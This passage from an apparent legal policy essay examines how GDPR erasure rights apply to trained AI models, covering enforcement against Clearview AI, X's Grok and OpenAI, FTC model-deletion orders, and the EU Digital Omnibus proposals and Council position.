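In the third scenario, a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous. The GDPR does not apply to running such a model, so the earlier violation does not affect its use. This appears to let the developer benefit from breaking the law, but authorities can still act against the training and the anonymisation. The developer also has to prove that the model is anonymous, which is close to impossible for a large language model.

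### Clearview AI and orders without effect

European authorities have tested their powers most often against Clearview AI, a US face-search company. In January 2021, Hamburg's data protection commissioner moved to have Clearview delete the numerical face template it had computed from one complainant's photographs, but not the photographs or anyone else's template.

Other authorities went much further. Italy and Greece each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete the data of people in their countries. In October 2022 France's CNIL also fined it €20 million and gave it two months to stop collecting data about people in France without a legal basis and to delete the data it already had, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. In 2023 the CNIL found no evidence that Clearview had complied and demanded €5.2 million for 52 days of delay. The Dutch authority fined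 the company €30.5 million in September 2024 and said it would examine whether its directors were personally liable.

Clearview responded that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the Dutch decision was unenforceable. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, arguing that the company had ignored the earlier decisions. The four fines alone total €90.5 million, but an authority can hardly collect money or inspect servers in a country where its decisions have no force.

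Each authority's order also covers only people in its own country, and a photograph rarely shows where someone lives. To comply fully, Clearview would have to work out who is in France or Italy, or delete far more than each order requires. A company with offices, customers or bank accounts in the EU has much more to lose from disobeying, so Clearview's behavior is weak evidence of how Meta or OpenAI would respond to an order.

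### Grok and ChatGPT

In August 2024 Ireland's DPC asked the Irish High Court to stop the social network X from using European users' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X had begun using them in May, before many users had a way to opt out. Two days after the application, X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. It made this commitment permanent on 4 September, and the DPC ended the court case. On the same day, the DPC asked the EDPB for the opinion on AI models.

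The DPC acted within weeks, and the agreement kept the posts out of later training. But the announced outcome did not require X to delete or retrain any model already trained on them. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether X's use of public posts to train Grok was lawful.

Italy's authority acted sooner and more forcefully against OpenAI. In March 2023 it temporarily banned the company from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. The authority lifted the restriction about a month later, after OpenAI gave people more information and a way to object to the use of their data in training. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign but did not order OpenAI to delete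 the model. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period.

A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. The temporary ban had led to an objection form within weeks, so it had more practical effect than the fine.

### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than the European authorities did in these cases, although the United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, whose photo app had told users it would delete their pictures if they deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had kept the pictures and had used some users' photos to develop face recognition. The company had to delete the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts, the face templates it had made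 without consent, and all face recognition models developed with users' photos.

WW, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order in 2022 over an app that collected children's data without their parents' permission. It paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the algorithms derived from those data. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete photographs of customers and the models built from them, after its face recognition system wrongly flagged people as likely shoplifters.

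These orders do not depend on whether a model has memorised anything. The FTC wants to deprive a company of what it gained from improperly obtained data, so it only needs to show that the company used the data to develop the model. Under the EDPB's third scenario, by contrast, a developer can keep a model if it proves that the model is anonymous. For someone like Maria, the American approach avoids the problem of showing what is in the parameters. But it gives her no personal right to have a model deleted, since the FTC decides which cases to bring.

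The FTC's cases were also easier than one involving a large language model would be. The companies agreed to settlements, the models served fairly narrow purposes, and the improper data made up a substantial or clearly defined part of the data they used. No comparable order shows how the FTC would treat a model trained on billions of web pages, some of which contained data the developer should not have used.

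### Whether one request justifies deleting a model

Deleting a whole language model because of one forum post would usually be disproportionate. Many people may depend on the model, and under the EDPB's criteria, the small amount of data and the high cost both favour the company. If tests show that the model reveals where Maria lives, the risk to her could still justify an order to retrain it by a certain date.

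The assessment changes if the company had no legal basis for most of its dataset. Millions of people then have the same claim, so the authority should weigh the cost of replacing the model against the whole violation. An order to delete the model would be easiest to defend if the company had ignored earlier warnings, couldn't separate the unlawful data from the rest and refused to retrain.

The cost of retraining is also a poor basis for leniency. In *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022), the legal scholar Tiffany Li warned that orders to delete models could hurt small companies more than large ones. A large company can afford to train a replacement, whereas a start-up may have only one model. But if authorities spare developers that can't afford to retrain, people's protection will depend on the finances of the company that took their data.

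Ordering a developer to delete its own copy of a published model may achieve very little, because the authority would also have to find everyone in the EU who runs a downloaded copy. An order to delete the hospital's synthetic data generator would be a mild remedy, because the hospital can fit a new one in minutes.

### What the Commission proposed

The GDPR may soon contain special rules for AI. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The part that postpones some duties under the AI Act is already in force, but the changes to the GDPR are still under negotiation.

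The Commission wants to add an Article 88c, which would confirm that organisations can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025) reproduces the text. An organisation would still have to weigh its interest against the interests of the people concerned, and other laws could still require consent. It would also have to limit the data it uses, inform people better and give them an "unconditional right to object". Maria could then object without explaining about her former partner, and the company could not respond that it had compelling reasons to continue.

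This would be a considerable improvement for her, but the Commission did not connect it properly to erasure. Article 17 provides for erasure after an objection under Article 21, but the new right would be in Article 88c, and the proposal does not amend Article 17 to include it. Maria could argue that storing her data after she has objected is unlawful, which is a separate ground for erasure, but the company could dispute this. PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections* reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, recommended putting the stronger right into Article 21. This would help, although lawmakers would still have to adjust the reference in Article 17.

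The proposal also leaves unclear how an objection affects a finished model. Article 88c covers the operation of AI as well as its development. If a model contains Maria's address, running it processes her data, so an unconditional objection should in theory stop the company from using the model in its current form. The Commission presumably did not intend to let one person shut down a chatbot, but Article 88c contains no exception for cost and no deadline for replacing the model.

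Another part of the wording is wrong. The safeguards are supposed to "protect against non-disclosure" of personal data that remains in a model. Read literally, this would require companies to ensure that the data is disclosed.

The Commission proposes a new exception to Article 9's prohibition on processing sensitive data. Developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting information about people's health, religion and the like. If they still found some in their datasets or models, they would have to remove it. If removal required "disproportionate effort", they could keep it but would have to prevent the model from using it in answers and anyone else from obtaining it.

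William Fry, an Irish law firm, thinks this would also limit requests for erasure. The proposal doesn't mention such requests, but the firm is probably right about the effect. At present, Maria can argue that the company is processing her health data unlawfully. If the company met the conditions of the new exception, she would lose that argument and would have to object instead. The company could then leave the information about her illness in the model and use a filter to keep it out of the output.

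A developer that publishes its model could not use this alternative as easily, because users can run the model without the filter. On a strict reading, the developer would have to remove the data or stop distributing the model.

A smaller change would make it easier for companies to refuse requests they consider excessive, including erasure requests. A company that refuses such a request now has to demonstrate that it is excessive. Under the Commission's text, it would only have to show reasonable grounds to believe so. An organisation that submits the same form for thousands of people might then find it harder to get an answer.

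### How the member states changed their minds

The Council of the EU, in which member states' governments vote, at first opposed Article 88c. Member states explicitly rejected it in a compromise text of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A later compromise in June still omitted the article, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). At the end of June, Germany and seven other countries obtained more time to examine the package, a move that AAVIT, a Czech industry association, welcomed in *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

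On 21 October the Council agreed on a position that brings the provision back as Article 88bis. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that companies could develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest without asking for consent, but would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected. The right to object in Article 21 would apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal basis.

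The Council's version gives people whose posts are in a web crawl weaker protection than the Commission's proposal. The Commission wanted an unconditional right to object, but the Council has in effect kept the current one. However, an objection under Article 21 already leads to erasure under Article 17, so the Council's version avoids the gap in the Commission's text.

The Council is stricter about leftover sensitive data. It would allow them only if a developer collected them incidentally, and the developer would have to delete them after finding them. According to Cornelißen, the developer could block the data instead only if deletion is technically impossible.

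A developer that has kept its training data can always retrain its model, even if this costs millions. If "technically impossible" is taken literally, Maria could insist on retraining where the Commission would allow a filter. But a developer that has deleted its training data could say that retraining is impossible. Lawmakers would need to rule out that excuse, for example by refusing the exception to developers that made retraining impossible themselves.

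The Council also wants an Article 25a on coded data, with a rule similar to the CJEU's SRB ruling. A firm that buys coded patient records for training and cannot identify the patients might therefore not have to erase their records, as long as it does not share them. The Council would relax the rules for reporting data breaches too, such as a hacker identifying a patient from the firm's model. Companies would have to report a breach to the authority only if it was likely to pose a high risk to people, and they would have 96 hours instead of 72.

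### The arguments over Article 88bis

Ireland, which held the Council presidency during the negotiations, presented the agreement as a way to help businesses. White reports that Ireland's minister for European affairs, Thomas Byrne, said the changes would lower compliance costs and encourage innovation, and that the foreign minister, Helen McEntee, said high privacy standards would remain. The Brussels think tank CERRE supports the underlying idea, arguing in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) that naming legitimate interest in the GDPR removes legal uncertainty that has held back AI development in Europe.

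noyb considers the provision a gift to large technology companies. noyb's *AI* (2026), published two days after the vote, calls it a "digital expropriation" that would make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful. It would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company and messages they wrote decades ago. noyb adds that the references to the right to object and to technical safeguards achieve nothing, because those rules apply anyway. It also expects American companies to benefit most, since few European firms have as much data or capital.

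noyb's criticism of the safeguards is largely justified. For a company that relies on legitimate interest, the reference to Article 21 adds nothing to the existing law. Extending the right to processing based on consent would be new, but people can already withdraw their consent.

The claim that AI training would become automatically lawful is less convincing. Article 6 remains the legal basis in both Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) and Cornelißen's account, and its test includes a balance of interests. noyb itself noted in *Digital Omnibus* that companies would still have to carry out the three-step test under the Commission's version. The practical risk is that authorities and courts will treat the test as a formality once the law names AI as an example. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, raised this concern about Article 88c and warned that it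 could make the right to object ineffective.

According to EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, the EDPB and EDPS consider a special provision unnecessary, but they welcome an exception for leftover sensitive data if its scope is clearer and safeguards apply throughout a system's life. Article 88bis would change little for companies that already pass the legitimate interest test. It would matter most in doubtful cases, where a person now has a chance of showing that the training was unlawful. If that person succeeds, they can have their data erased without having to object, and authorities have grounds for the orders in Opinion 28/2024. A broader permission to train would therefore weaken both the right to erasure and the authorities' power to issue those orders, even if lawmakers left Articles 17 and 58 unchanged.

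Others share some of noyb's doubts. According to Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), the law professor Douwe Korff welcomes the retreat from the narrower definition of personal data, but finds that other changes under discussion would weaken the rights to object and to an effective remedy. Kitson's *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (2026) reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals surveyed in Ireland's financial sector opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent. The group is small and from one industry, but its members would have to apply the new rules, and one might have expected them to welcome simpler ones.

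The vote in the Council did not fully follow this split. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. According to Cornelißen, the German government mainly objected to weak protection for trade secrets. Germany was unlikely to be defending the right to object, because a German proposal that noyb had published in September would have given AI companies even more freedom.

The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* (European Parliament) lists Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees as jointly responsible. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart in early October. Rudl expects a position in February 2027, after which Parliament, the Council and the Commission must agree on a common text. Until then, the existing GDPR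 applies to Maria's requests.

### Reforms that would go further

Neither version of the Omnibus defines what it means to erase someone from a model. A legal definition could settle whether an output filter is enough. It would have to cover the influence of a person's data on the model as well as the model's answers, because removing one may leave the other. A definition based only on tests would be easy to satisfy with weak tests. It would be safer to require an approved procedure, such as retraining without the data, and then an attack test to check the result. Lawmakers should leave the technical details to guidance that the EDPB can update, since a method that looks secure now may later fail.

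Besides a definition, the law would need a deadline for companies to act. It could require developers to replace each model within, say, 12 months with one trained from scratch without the data of anyone who had made a valid request. If requests arrived evenly over the year, people would wait six months on average, plus training time. That is longer than the GDPR's limit of three months, so lawmakers would have to make an exception and require filters in the meantime. The costs would be predictable, and minimal for developers that already replace their models every year.

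The rule would be harder on small developers and on those that keep extending an old model instead of training a new one. They could be given more time if their models passed tests for memorised personal data. A fixed date would also help people whose individual cases are weak. Maria would have to prove only that she had a right to have her post erased, not that the post justifies a new training run.

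Collective requests could achieve some of this without new technical rules. Under Article 80 of the GDPR, people can already authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue on their behalf. Lawmakers could extend this to erasure requests and require companies to assess the cost of retraining for the whole group. But the company would still have to find each person's data separately, and the organisation would hold a sensitive list of people who want to be forgotten. Someone in immediate danger should not have to wait until enough others join.

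Where removal is impossible, compensation may be the only remedy left. Article 82 already entitles people to compensation for harm caused by a violation of the GDPR. The CJEU ruled in 2023 that even minor harm qualifies, but the person has to prove it. In November 2024, in a case about details that strangers had scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of one's data can itself count as harm. It suggested that €100 might be appropriate.

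Article 82 gives Maria no compensation for a lawful refusal. If an authority accepts that retraining would be disproportionate, the company has not violated the GDPR by keeping its model. A new rule could require payment in such cases. At €100 per person, 90,000 valid claims would cost the company €9 million, roughly the price of the training run it wanted to avoid. The rule would therefore give the company a reason to retrain when many people are affected, without forcing it to retrain for a single person.

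Companies could treat the payment as the price of keeping people's data. For Maria, €100 would not make up for her former partner learning her address. A company should therefore have to provide an effective filter and a date for replacing the model as well as compensation, and if it could have removed her data at reasonable cost, it should not be allowed to pay instead.
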